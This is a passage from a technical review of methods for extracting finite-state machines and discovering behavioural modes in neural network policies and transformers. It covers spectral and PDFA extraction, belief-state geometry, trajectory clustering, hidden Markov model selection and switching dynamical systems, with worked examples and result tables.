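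Games with more randomness help distinguish between these explanations. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole from randomized starting positions, the pruned machine has four states and two decision points. It pushes left until the pole's velocity crosses a threshold, then pushes right. An analyst could name these states. In Lunar Lander, pruning left 184 of 195 decision points in one machine and 230 of 249 in another, so most of the choices matter, but there are too many to summarize. In versions of the Atari games with added randomness, most of the machines' states were not shared between episodes.

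Minimization also lowered the score in Lunar Lander, from 204.9 to 147 in one case and from 180.4 to 165 in the other, while the Atari scores stayed the same. This is probably because a new landing can reach a table entry that the recordings never filled, whereas a deterministic Atari game repeats what was recorded.

Pruning is useful as an experiment, but the pruned machine no longer models the network. The Pong policy does alternate between loops, and an operator might well notice. For mode-confusion analysis, the unpruned machine is the one to check.

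### Continuous control

Thrusters and steering wheels take continuous commands, so the outputs need rounding too. Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, did this for a simulated underwater platform that must hold its position against waves. The waves push up to 50% harder than the thrusters can, so the platform can't stay still, and the policy does best if it anticipates their rhythm.

One extension of the method of Koul and colleagues adds an autoencoder for actions. Its four three-valued units allow 81 distinct commands, of which the policy used 80. The extension also changes the training of the autoencoder for hidden states, penalizing the error after two passes as well as after one. This is because a rounded hidden state goes through the autoencoder again at every step, so small errors can build up. The fully rounded policy collected about 12% less reward than the original policy.

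Across 400 episodes, the policy used 16,931 distinct memory strings, which minimization reduced to 114 states. This machine was still too complicated to interpret, so Lu and Liu kept only the states that occurred in at least 17 of 20 episodes. That left the starting state and five states in which all three thrust components are at their limits. In 14 of the 20 episodes, the policy settled into a repeating cycle among these states, in step with the waves. This behavior resembles that of the switching controllers engineers design by hand for systems whose actuators are often at full power, and is good evidence that a policy trained for continuous control can develop implicit modes.

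The list of modes is incomplete, however. Three thrust components, each at its upper or lower limit, allow eight combinations, and the waves in the three directions were independent, so the policy probably uses the other three combinations in some episodes. Selecting states by how many episodes share them also makes it harder to find rare transitions like those the Breakout machine missed. And the six-state machine leaves out what the policy does between the moments of full thrust.

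### Controllers with a preset amount of memory

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents Lexpop, a system that trains a recurrent policy and then extracts a finite-state controller small enough to evaluate exactly. The controller chooses each action from its memory state and the current observation. Lexpop applies to problems in which the controller observes only part of the situation but the analyst has a complete probabilistic model of the environment. The controller and the environment together form a Markov chain, which a model checker uses to compute the controller's expected score. The researchers could only estimate the original network's score from simulations.

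Two methods for extracting the controller work from recorded observations and actions, without reading the hidden states. One is Alergia, the state-merging algorithm. The other trains a second network to imitate the first, using a memory layer with one unit for each memory state. With $k$ units, this layer allows exactly $k$ memory states, whereas three-level rounding allows $3^k$, which can become unmanageably large.

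The memory layer produces a score $p_i$ for each memory state, and the finished controller picks one at random, favoring high scores. A random pick gives training nothing to adjust, so during training the layer uses a blend of the states instead:

$$y = \text{softmax}\big((p + g)/\tau\big)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and $g$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution. As training lowers the temperature $\tau$, the blend gets closer to a single state. The researchers then fill in the controller's whole table by feeding every combination of memory state and observation into the imitating network. For combinations that never occurred in the recordings, the entries come from the imitating network's extrapolation, not from the original policy.

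The table shows typical scores over ten runs on some of the test problems, where higher is better:

| Problem | Original policy | Alergia (memory states) | Imitating network (memory states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| rocks-16 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| network-5-10-8 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| evade-n17 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

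Three memory states come remarkably close on the drone problem, which has 520,000 states. Hudák and colleagues set three as the maximum in advance, so the result doesn't show that the original policy has three modes. Alergia found between 4 and 20 memory states in the same recordings.

The researchers also trained policies to handle families of up to 12,000 environments, and scored each extracted controller on its worst case. The extracted controllers fell further behind here, and on one large family of obstacle-avoidance problems, the gap widened as the neural policy improved. When the researchers gave the imitating network ordinary continuous memory in place of the memory states, it performed about as well as the original, so they concluded that the limit on memory caused the gap, not the training. A policy for many environments has to identify which one it is in as well as choose actions,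 and ten memory states were apparently too few for the hardest families.

Hudák and colleagues' guarantees apply to the extracted controller, which is enough if the controller will replace the network. If the network will still be used, a controller that matches its score is weak evidence of how the network behaves. The pruned Pong machine gets the full score while playing the wrong loop in some rounds, and two controllers can both evade a pursuer 85% of the time while turning in opposite directions. To test whether a machine makes the same decisions as the network, an analyst has to give both the same history and compare their actions at each step.

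## State machines from transformers and probabilistic sequence models

The recurrent networks in the previous section stored their memory in one hidden vector, and most of them produced a single answer at each step, such as "accept" or "push left". A language model instead outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Two histories rarely lead to exactly the same probabilities, so if we group histories into a state only when the model predicts identical futures for them, nearly every history becomes its own state.

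Transformers add another difficulty because their record of past input grows with the text. Each attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token, and later steps use all of them. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* takes the vector just before the output layer as the state. That vector determines the current output, but the next step uses the stored keys and values instead. Two histories can therefore share the same vector and still diverge on the same next input, which can't happen with the states of an automaton.

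### Weighted and probabilistic automata

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) has the states and transitions of a DFA, and each state also has a probability distribution over the next token. An n-gram model is a simple PDFA whose state is the last $n-1$ tokens.

A weighted automaton is more flexible. One with $d$ states keeps a row of $d$ numbers. It starts from a row $\alpha$, multiplies it by a matrix $M_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$ it reads, and finally multiplies by a column $\beta$ to get a single number:

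$$f(w) = \alpha\, M_{w_1} M_{w_2} \cdots M_{w_n}\, \beta$$

A DFA is the special case in which the row always contains a single 1, marking the current state. A hidden Markov model, which moves randomly among hidden states and emits symbols, is the case in which all the numbers are probabilities. In general, the weights can be negative, and the automaton is "in" all its states at once to different degrees.

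### The Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix of a function $f$ has a row for every prefix $p$ and a column for every suffix $s$, and the entry for $p$ and $s$ is $f(ps)$. The observation table of L\* is a small part of this matrix. L\* builds an automaton with one state for each distinct row, but a weighted automaton can have fewer states because it can compute some rows as weighted sums of others. The minimum number of states is the rank of the matrix, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others.

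This works because $f(ps)$ is the automaton's row of numbers after $p$, multiplied by a column that depends only on $s$, so with $d$ states, every row of the matrix is a linear combination of the same $d$ rows. Conversely, if every row of the matrix is a linear combination of $d$ of its rows, the weights in those combinations can serve as the automaton's $d$ numbers.

*Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains* (2019) uses a small example with one symbol, $a$, and $f(a^j) = 2^j - 1$. The corner of its Hankel matrix looks like this:

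| Prefix | ε | a | aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| a | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| aa | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The third row is three times the second minus twice the first, and the same rule gives every later row, so the rank is 2. A weighted automaton can keep two numbers, starting with $(0, 1)$, and replace $(x, y)$ with $(y, 3y - 2x)$ each time it reads $a$. Its output is $x$, which gives 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, .... But all the rows are different, so L\* would never finish. The automaton's pair of numbers never repeats, so it has two states in the algebraic sense but no modes.

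Spectral extraction applies this to a trained network. The analyst picks a finite set of prefixes and suffixes, fills in the matrix by running the network, and uses a singular value decomposition to split it into independent parts ordered by size. Keeping the $r$ largest parts gives an automaton with $r$ states. For each symbol $\sigma$, the analyst then computes $M_\sigma$ using a second matrix with entries $f(p\sigma s)$. An analyst can also use counterexamples to choose the rows and columns. In *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (2020), each counterexample raises the rank by one, so learning a target with $n$ states takes $n$ counterexamples.

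### Queries with a tolerance

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, objected that spectral extraction may return something that isn't a probability distribution, and that its states are harder to read than those of a PDFA. They adapted L\* to extract PDFAs. Each cell of their table holds the probability of a sequence's last token given everything before it, because the probability of a whole sequence shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer, which would make all long sequences look alike. Two rows count as equal if their corresponding entries differ by at most a tolerance $t$, usually 0.1.

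Equality within a tolerance isn't transitive. With $t = 0.1$, 0.30 counts as equal to 0.38, and 0.38 to 0.46, but 0.30 doesn't count as equal to 0.46. The algorithm therefore has to form groups in which every pair of rows is equal within the tolerance, and keep splitting them until each token leads from any given group to only one group.

The researchers compared their PDFAs with spectral extraction and n-grams on recurrent networks trained on different languages, including several from a prediction contest called SPiCe. The errors below are the share of cases in which the extracted model and the network disagree about the most likely next token:

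| Training language | States in the PDFA | PDFA error | Best spectral error | Best n-gram error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of nine states | 9 | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |
| SPiCe 1 (20 symbols) | 152 | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% |
| SPiCe 2 (10 symbols) | 962 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 4 (33 symbols) | 4,999 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 6 (60 symbols) | 5,000 | 59.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

The method recovered the nine-state cycle exactly. On the last two languages, its automaton was still growing when it reached the size limit, and an n-gram model, which uses only a table of recent symbols, did much better. Weiss and colleagues concede that n-grams keep a strong advantage on natural languages.

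The number of states depends heavily on the tolerance, $t$. On SPiCe 1, $t = 0.1$ gave a single state. The researchers got the 152 states after halving the tolerance and removing two cutoffs that made the algorithm skip rare sequences. A tolerance of 0.1 is dangerous for mode-confusion analysis. If a network issues a warning 8% of the time in one condition and never in another, the two conditions count as equal unless they differ in some other way.

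Later work made the queries more practical. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) adapted L# to networks that output only the probability of a whole string. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) applied PDFA learning to GPT-2, an early large language model, while restricting the text it could generate.

### Belief states

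Suppose someone can see whether a room is getting warmer but can't see the heater. Each minute, the thermostat stays in its current mode, Heating or Idle, with probability 0.9. The temperature rises in 80% of Heating minutes and 20% of Idle minutes. The best the observer can do is track the probability of each mode, and these probabilities together are called a belief state.

If the observer starts at 50%, one rise takes the probability of Heating to 80% and a second takes it to 92%. A rise followed by a fall leaves it at 42%, and two falls leave it at 8%. The observer's belief can take infinitely many values, even though the thermostat has only two modes. Rounding each belief to the more likely mode doesn't give a reliable machine. Both 42% and 8% round to Idle, but another rise takes the first to 75%, which rounds to Heating, and the second to 44%, which still rounds to Idle.

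In general, let $\eta$ be the row of probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ hold the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one while emitting $x$. After the observer sees $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the weighted automaton's update with rescaling.

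In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for these beliefs inside small transformers. One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. They trained a transformer only to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from its residual stream (the vector that the layers read and add to at each position) to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in a plane within the 64-dimensional space of these vectors. It emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the center of the triangle.

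A second process, RRXOR, has only 36 belief states, so a finite machine can track them exactly. Many of these states give the same probabilities for the next token and differ only in their predictions for later tokens. The researchers found these states in all the layers taken together, but not in any single layer. An extraction method that reads only the final vector could merge such states and lose the kind of distinction that makes a hidden mode surprising.

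### Testing whether clusters are states

A belief that an analyst can decode isn't necessarily a usable state. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether clustering a transformer's activations recovers the states of a process whose rules are known. Each process has four hidden states and six symbols. The transition probabilities between hidden states are the same in every process, and only the probabilities of emitting each symbol differ. In the easy setting, three of the states each have a symbol that they emit at least 72% of the time. In the hard setting, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time.

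He trained five two-layer transformers for each setting, and all predicted almost as well as an ideal observer. He then used k-means to sort the activations after the second layer into four clusters, and matched each cluster to a hidden state using the true states in a separate set of sequences. On new sequences, he counted the transitions between clusters and compared their frequencies with the true transition probabilities. The error is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Guessing that every next state is equally likely would give an error of about 0.37.

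| Source of the four states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy setting, the clusters do better than shuffled and random labels, but a network with random weights does almost as well, and the small difference could easily be chance. Each symbol in this setting nearly identifies the state that emitted it, and even a network with random weights retains information about recent symbols. Only the medium setting shows a clear effect of training. In the hard setting, the clusters are no better than random labels, although the network still predicts well. This is probably because each symbol provides so little evidence about the state that beliefs change smoothly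 without forming four groups.

The control that clusters the last four symbols did worse than random labels, but a linear map from the same four symbols recovered the ideal beliefs at least as accurately as one from the trained network. K-means is apparently just a poor way to find states in raw symbols, so the control is less informative than it looks. Beliefs were also about as easy to decode from the untrained network as from the trained one, so a high decoding score alone proves little. This doesn't undermine the fractal that Shai and colleagues found, because it became clearer during training.

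To test whether the clusters affect the output, Abdullah X also replaced the activation at one position with the center of a cluster and measured how far the output was from what the corresponding hidden state would emit. In the easy setting, this distance fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the right cluster and rose to 0.938 with a wrong one. In the medium setting, it fell from 0.385 to 0.188 with the right cluster, and a wrong cluster made almost no difference. In the hard setting, right and wrong clusters worked equally well.

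Even in the easy setting, the four-state machine leaves out some memory, because the previous two clusters predicted the next one slightly better than the most recent cluster alone did. The experiment also gave K-means the correct number of states and used true labels to name them, and neither is available for a network with implicit modes.

### Reducing a transformer to a weighted automaton

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, take a mathematical route. They rewrite attention as a recurrent network and then apply spectral extraction to that. Their transformer has one layer. At position $n$, the current token supplies a query vector $q_n$. Each token $i$ so far gets a score $s_i = q_n \cdot k_i$ from its key $k_i$, and the output is an average of the values $v_i$ with weights proportional to $e^{s_i}$. A recurrence can compute this average in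 one pass by keeping two quantities:

$$g_i = \log\big(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\big), \qquad f_i = e^{s_i - g_i}\, v_i + e^{g_{i-1} - g_i} f_{i-1}$$

Here $g_i$ is the logarithm of the total weight so far and $f_i$ is the average so far. The published theorem then mistakenly divides $f_n$ by the total weight again, and removing that division fixes the theorem. For two tokens with scores of 0 and values of 2 and 4, the recurrence already gives the correct average, 3, and the extra division turns it into 1.5.

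The fixed query is a more serious problem. Every score uses $q_n$, which is computed from the last token, so the recurrence can't start until the last token is available. The next token has a new query that changes all the earlier scores, and $g_n$ and $f_n$ don't contain enough information to recompute them. The pair can therefore be used to calculate one output, but the network couldn't carry it from one position to the next as a state.

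A repair is possible for this transformer because it has one layer and no information about positions, so its query depends only on the current token. A recurrence could keep a separate pair for every token in the vocabulary and use the current token's pair at each step. But such a transformer ignores the order of everything before the current token. In a second layer, the queries depend on the whole history and can take an unlimited number of values, so the repair no longer works.

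The second half of the reduction builds a Hankel matrix from all strings up to length $\theta$. If the matrix has rank $r$, an automaton with $r$ states reproduces the recurrent network exactly on those strings. With fewer states, the error is bounded by a multiple of what the decomposition discards. The proof doesn't show that the rank is small, and the rank can be infinite when there is no limit on length. For example, if attention weighs all tokens equally and the output is the share of $a$'s, then $f(b^i a^j) = j/(i+j)$. The rows for $b$, $bb$, $bbb$ and so on are linearly independent, so no weighted automaton with finitely many states matches this layer at every length.

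The matrix has about $|\Sigma|^{2\theta}$ entries, where $|\Sigma|$ is the vocabulary size. With three symbols and strings of up to five symbols, it has 364 rows and about 132,000 entries. With 50,000 tokens and strings of up to two tokens, it has about 2.5 billion rows and $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries. Agarwal and colleagues describe this growth as a fundamental bottleneck and have not run the method on a real transformer.

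Exact correspondences exist for simplified transformers. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) surveys results for models in which attention picks only the single highest-scoring position. These models can't determine whether a symbol has occurred an even or odd number of times in texts of arbitrary length. A DFA needs only two states to do this, and a system must track the same information if one button switches a mode on and off. The proof doesn't cover the softmax attention of practical transformers, which is harder to analyze.

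### Large language models

The most direct evidence about large language models concerns belief states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, without training the language models on these processes. After enough symbols, a linear map from the best layer's activations accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the correct beliefs. Replacing the belief stored at the last ten positions moved the predictions towards those implied by the new belief.

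The chosen processes have low randomness and distinctive geometry, so the result may not extend to others. It also remains open whether the belief affects anything beyond the next token, and it would need that lasting influence to behave like a mode.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compared 12 open models with several known prediction algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models. No single algorithm matched the models in every case. They also found that a small transformer trained on one three-state process computes something very close to a formula applied to the last eight symbols. Written as a finite-state machine, this formula would have $3^8 = 6{,}561$ states, one for each possible eight-symbol window, and none would correspond to the three states of the process.

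Work on ordinary text also points to continuous states. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built a matrix related to the Hankel matrix from the logarithms of a model's next-token probabilities, with histories as rows and possible continuations as columns. For a range of open models, this matrix was close to low rank, and the low-rank approximation remained about as accurate for larger matrices. The equivalent simple model again compresses the history into a vector of real numbers, updated by a separate matrix for each token, rather than dividing it into modes.

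*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to a discrete mode in natural language. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, switching to a neighboring direction on a ring about every 20 tokens. He then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A linear map from the transformer's activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, versus 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the original model. The map accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs. For a second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, the figure was 41% on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognizing the eight directions and little from learning their order. Jerpelea could fit the map only because he had planted the variable and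 recorded its value at every token.

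## Finding behavioural modes by clustering trajectories

An ordinary policy has no planted variable like Jerpelea's to check against, and an exact finite-state machine is often too large to read. Trajectory clustering is a less ambitious method that groups similar segments of a policy's trajectories, without labels, and treats each group as a candidate mode.

The analyst runs the policy and records its observations, actions and activations (the outputs of the network's units) at every step. This can give hundreds of numbers per step, so the analyst compresses them to a few dimensions. The analyst then cuts each run into segments, groups similar segments, and counts how often each group follows each other group. Dividing the counts by each group's total gives a machine with probabilities on its transitions.

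### Early maps of Atari policies

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, built an early version of this pipeline for deep Q-networks, which estimate the future score of each available action in a game. For each game they recorded 120,000 moments, with 512 activations per moment. They compressed these to two coordinates with t-SNE, a method that draws similar points close together on a map, and added the network's estimate of the future score as a third. Their version of k-means takes time into account:

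$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_j - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

The method assigns each moment to the cluster whose center $\mu_i$ is closest to the whole window of moments around it. This prevents the labels from switching rapidly back and forth, but it can erase a mode much shorter than the window, which was up to 15 moments long.

For Breakout, the automatic clusters largely matched those the researchers had drawn by hand. The clusters showed that the policy first digs a tunnel through the left side of the bricks and then keeps the ball above them. One hand-drawn cluster turned out to contain examples of a bug in the game emulator that sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel.

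The clusters were readable partly because of choices the researchers made. They considered only models with 15 to 25 clusters, because larger ones were too cumbersome to analyze and smaller ones too simple. They also dropped transitions with a probability below 0.1, which removes rare mode changes, as voting over transitions does.

The researchers also showed how much the recorded features matter with a small example, in which an agent in a maze fetches a ball and carries it back along an overlapping route. Clustering by position mixes the two trips, although the agent is doing opposite things. The clusters matched the agent's behaviour only after the researchers mirrored the coordinates of the return trip, which moved it to a separate part of the map.

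### Seventeen clusters or forty-two

Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied a policy for Mountain Car, a standard control task in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Unless the car already has enough energy, it must first reverse up the left hill to gain speed. It loses one point per step and gets 100 for reaching the goal, so a higher score means a faster trip.

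They ran the trained policy from 100 starting states, spaced evenly over the possible positions and velocities, and recorded the 64 activations of the network's second-to-last layer. Using principal component analysis, a standard linear method, they found that 13 dimensions accounted for about 99.9% of the variance, a threshold they had set by trial and error. They then compressed the activations to 13 dimensions with PaCMAP, a nonlinear method. They chose PaCMAP's most influential setting by drawing two-dimensional maps and picking the one with the clearest separation.

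The clustering algorithm was TRACLUS, which cuts each trajectory where its direction changes sharply and compares the resulting segments by distance and angle. A segment with enough close neighbours becomes a core segment, and the segments close to it join its cluster. TRACLUS labels the rest as noise.

Clustering the original 64 activations gave 17 clusters, and clustering the compressed version gave 42. Remman and Lekkas preferred the 42 because some of the 17 mixed behaviors. One included a car speeding up to the right, braking while moving right, and speeding up to the left. One of the 42 also seemed to mix behaviors, but they attributed this to the policy acting poorly in that region. They therefore explained mixed behavior differently in the two cases, and the method provides no way to determine whether the clustering or the policy is responsible.

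Remman and Lekkas showed that the policy could be improved. From one starting state, forcing a single push to the left at the beginning raised the score from 17 to 22, so the car arrived five steps sooner. From another, forcing three pushes to the right saved four steps. This is good evidence that the policy made mistakes there, but it doesn't show that the clusters are modes or that 42 is a better count than 17. They also acknowledge that in such a simple task, domain knowledge alone could have revealed the mistakes.

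Every boundary between clusters becomes a possible mode change in the machine. If the right number of clusters is 17, many of the indirect mode changes found in the 42-state machine won't be real, whereas the smaller machine will lack some real ones if the right number is 42. When the right number is unknown, the safest findings are those that hold for a range of settings.

*Learning from the Test* reports how the count depends on a single setting. The method grouped whole runs, taken from starting states where the tested agent did badly, by repeatedly merging the two closest groups. Merging stops at a threshold, expressed as a fraction of the largest merging distance. The table shows the average number of groups:

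| Task | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| Mountain Car | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Acrobot | 279.0 | 130.6 | 54.8 |
| Hopper | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Walker2D | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |

The number of patterns found for Mountain Car is fairly stable, though far from the 17 or 42 that Remman and Lekkas found by clustering segments of runs for a different policy. For CartPole, the number is four or a hundred, depending on the threshold.

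Clusters may also reflect the environment or the task rather than the policy. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this often happens with standard clustering of recorded runs. A car driving uphill produces different data from one on a flat road, even if both controllers follow the same policy. Grouping runs by their decisions instead can produce several equally good groupings. If two runs contain conflicting decisions in the same situation, they belong in different groups, but a third run that never reaches that situation fits in either.

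### Segments that fit no cluster

TRACLUS labelled many of the Mountain Car segments as noise. Remman and Lekkas put each of these into the cluster with the nearest segments, repeating this until the clusters stopped changing. Every segment then belongs to a cluster, but this hides rare behaviour.

Suppose a driving policy brakes hard in 5 of 1,000 segments, and a core segment needs at least eight close neighbors. The five hard-braking segments have too few neighbors to form a cluster, so the algorithm labels them as noise. If reassignment then adds them to a cluster of gentle approaches, the machine has no hard-braking mode.

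Reassignment can also create transitions that never happened. If a run goes from cluster A through a noise segment to cluster B, reassigning that segment to cluster C adds transitions from A to C and from C to B to the counts. It is safer to keep the noise as a separate "unclassified" state and look at its segments one by one.

### Hidden Markov models

Clustering usually forms the groups first and counts transitions afterwards. A hidden Markov model estimates both together. It assumes that the system is in one of $N$ modes at each step, that the next mode depends only on the current one, and that each mode has its own distribution of measurements:

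$$\Pr(S_t = j \mid S_{t-1} = i) = \gamma_{ij}, \qquad X_t \sim p(x \mid S_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the mode at step $t$ and $X_t$ is what the analyst recorded, such as an action or a vector of activations. A fitting algorithm looks for the transition probabilities and distributions that make the recording most likely.

More modes almost always fit better, so the analyst needs a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where the lowest value wins:

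$$\text{BIC} = -2 \log L + p \log T$$

$L$ is the likelihood of the recording, $p$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of steps. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) tested the BIC on simulated animal movements with two true states. For each kind of data, they generated 100 recordings of 5,000 steps and fitted models with two to five states. They also tried the integrated completed likelihood (ICL), which favors clearly separate states.

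| Simulated data | BIC chose two states | ICL chose two states |
|---|---|---|
| Model assumptions correct | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% of measurements are outliers | 30% | 58% |
| Switching depends on the time of day | 14% | 100% |
| Measurements drift within a state | 5% | 100% |
| One state has a different distribution of durations | 0% | 100% |

The extra states fit patterns in the data that the model's assumptions leave out. The problem gets worse with long recordings, which are easy to make when the policy runs in a simulator. In these simulations, a third state added six parameters. At 5,000 steps, it had to raise the log-likelihood by about 26, or 0.005 per step, to improve the BIC. At 120,000 steps, an improvement of 0.0003 per step would be enough, so even a trivial misfit could produce a new "mode". The ICL did well here because the two states were distinct, but Pohle and colleagues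 found that it does much worse than the BIC when true states overlap.

The same problem occurs with real data. *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models* (Khalil and Leung, 2026) analyzes trading in Microsoft shares. The BIC selected 30 states, the maximum allowed, while the paper's own method, which discounts states that behave alike, selected 15.

### How long a mode lasts

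The last row of the table concerns an assumption that is easy to overlook. If a mode continues with probability $\gamma_{ii}$ at every step, the chance that a visit lasts exactly $k$ steps is

$$\Pr(k) = \gamma_{ii}^{\,k-1}(1 - \gamma_{ii})$$

The most likely duration of a visit is always a single step. In Henzinger's thermostat, for example, the room takes 1.00 units of time to cool. If the analyst takes ten measurements per unit, a model with $\gamma_{ii} = 0.9$ has the correct average of ten steps in Idle. But it predicts that 10% of visits last one step and only about 4% last ten, whereas every visit lasts about ten. A better fit requires splitting Idle into several states that follow one another, as a finite-state machine does when it counts.

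A hidden semi-Markov model gives each mode its own distribution of durations, so Idle can remain one mode. The choice of distribution then becomes a setting alongside the number of states, as in *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026).

Short state durations can also reveal a bad fit. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues fitted five-state hidden Markov models to the hidden activity of recurrent policies for Lunar Lander. An ordinary recurrent network oscillated with a period of about four steps, in episodes of about 500 steps. The model still returned five states, but their low probabilities of continuing from one step to the next showed that they only followed the oscillation. In a network whose units each had only positive or only negative outgoing connections,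 the states lasted longer and matched hand-written flight phases, such as braking and touchdown preparation, much better.

This match is weaker evidence of modes than it seems. The phases are defined mostly by the lander's position and speed, so hidden activity that only tracked those would match them too. The rules also failed to classify 28% to 40% of steps, which went into the "free fall" phase by default. Both policies also performed poorly, with average scores of −6 and 45 in the settings that Wang and colleagues analyzed, far below those of the Lunar Lander policies that Danesh and colleagues studied.

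### Switching linear dynamical systems

A hidden Markov model describes each mode by its typical measurements. A switching linear dynamical system describes it by how the measurements change. It has a continuous state $x_t$, which follows a different linear rule in each mode $z_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = A_{z_t} x_t + b_{z_t} + \text{noise}$$

The thermostat's room fits this form almost exactly. With ten measurements per unit of time, the temperature follows $x_{t+1} = 0.990\,x_t$ when the heater is off and $x_{t+1} = 0.990\,x_t + 0.498$ when it is on. At 20 degrees, it takes two consecutive temperature readings to identify the mode.

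In the basic version, the modes switch with fixed probabilities, so Heating is as likely to end at 19.5 degrees as at 20.9. The recurrent version, whose equations *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) sets out, makes switching depend on the continuous state. One way to write this is

$$\Pr(z_{t+1} = j \mid z_t = i, x_t) \propto \exp(r_{ij} + w_{ij} \cdot x_t)$$

With suitable weights, Heating almost never ends below 21 degrees and almost always ends above it. Modes also last for realistic lengths of time without extra states. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) compared both kinds of switching on simulated data in which the continuous state influenced the switches. The model with fixed probabilities recovered the modes less accurately.

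Neuroscientists fit these models to brain recordings, and an analyst could also fit them to a policy's activations. But *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2025), a study of people moving a cursor by brain activity, points out that the recurrent version can approximate smooth nonlinear systems by joining linear pieces. If a policy steers along a smooth curve, the model may fit the curve with three straight lines and so produce three modes. The boundaries between them would depend on the fit, not on any switch in the policy.

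### Stability

An analyst can test whether discovered modes reappear on different data by splitting the recorded runs randomly in half, clustering each half separately, and using both results to label the same new runs. If moments grouped together in one labeling are often in different groups in the other, the groups are unreliable. Remman and Lekkas didn't report such a test.

Passing this test isn't enough. In *A cautious user's guide in applying HMMs to physical systems*, Schweiger, Saurabh and Pressé (2025) simulated a particle jiggling in a single valley, where there is nothing to switch between. Selecting the number of states by BIC gave three, and the result was almost identical to a model with three states fixed in advance. With two valleys and very frequent, noise-free measurements, the same method gave five states, the most they tried. Averaging over time or adding noise brought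 the number down to two. The sampling rate is therefore one of the settings to vary.

Retraining with different random seeds shows whether a mode recurs across networks. If it appears in every network, the task probably encourages it. A mode found in only one network may still be real, and it matters if that network is the one in the vehicle. Activations from separately trained networks aren't directly comparable, because their units have no common order. One solution is to give both networks the same recorded observations and compare which moments their activations group together. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) handles a similar problem in language models by computing all representations with a frozen copy of the original model, so that training can't change how they are measured.

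### Prediction

A mode should also help predict behavior in runs the analyst didn't use to find it. Predictions that use the mode should be more accurate than predictions from the current observation alone, because a cluster that only duplicates information in the observation adds nothing. Clusters from a network with random weights are another useful baseline, as the transformer experiments showed.

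Zahavy and colleagues built their clusters from 100 games and tested them on 60 others. During each test game, they checked whether the transitions between clusters looked more like those of the best or the worst earlier games, and stopped the game when the worst became more likely. The games they didn't stop scored 36% higher than the full set in Breakout, 20% higher in Seaquest and 4.7% higher in Pacman. So the clusters carry information about new games, though a summary of the position on the screen might have done as well.

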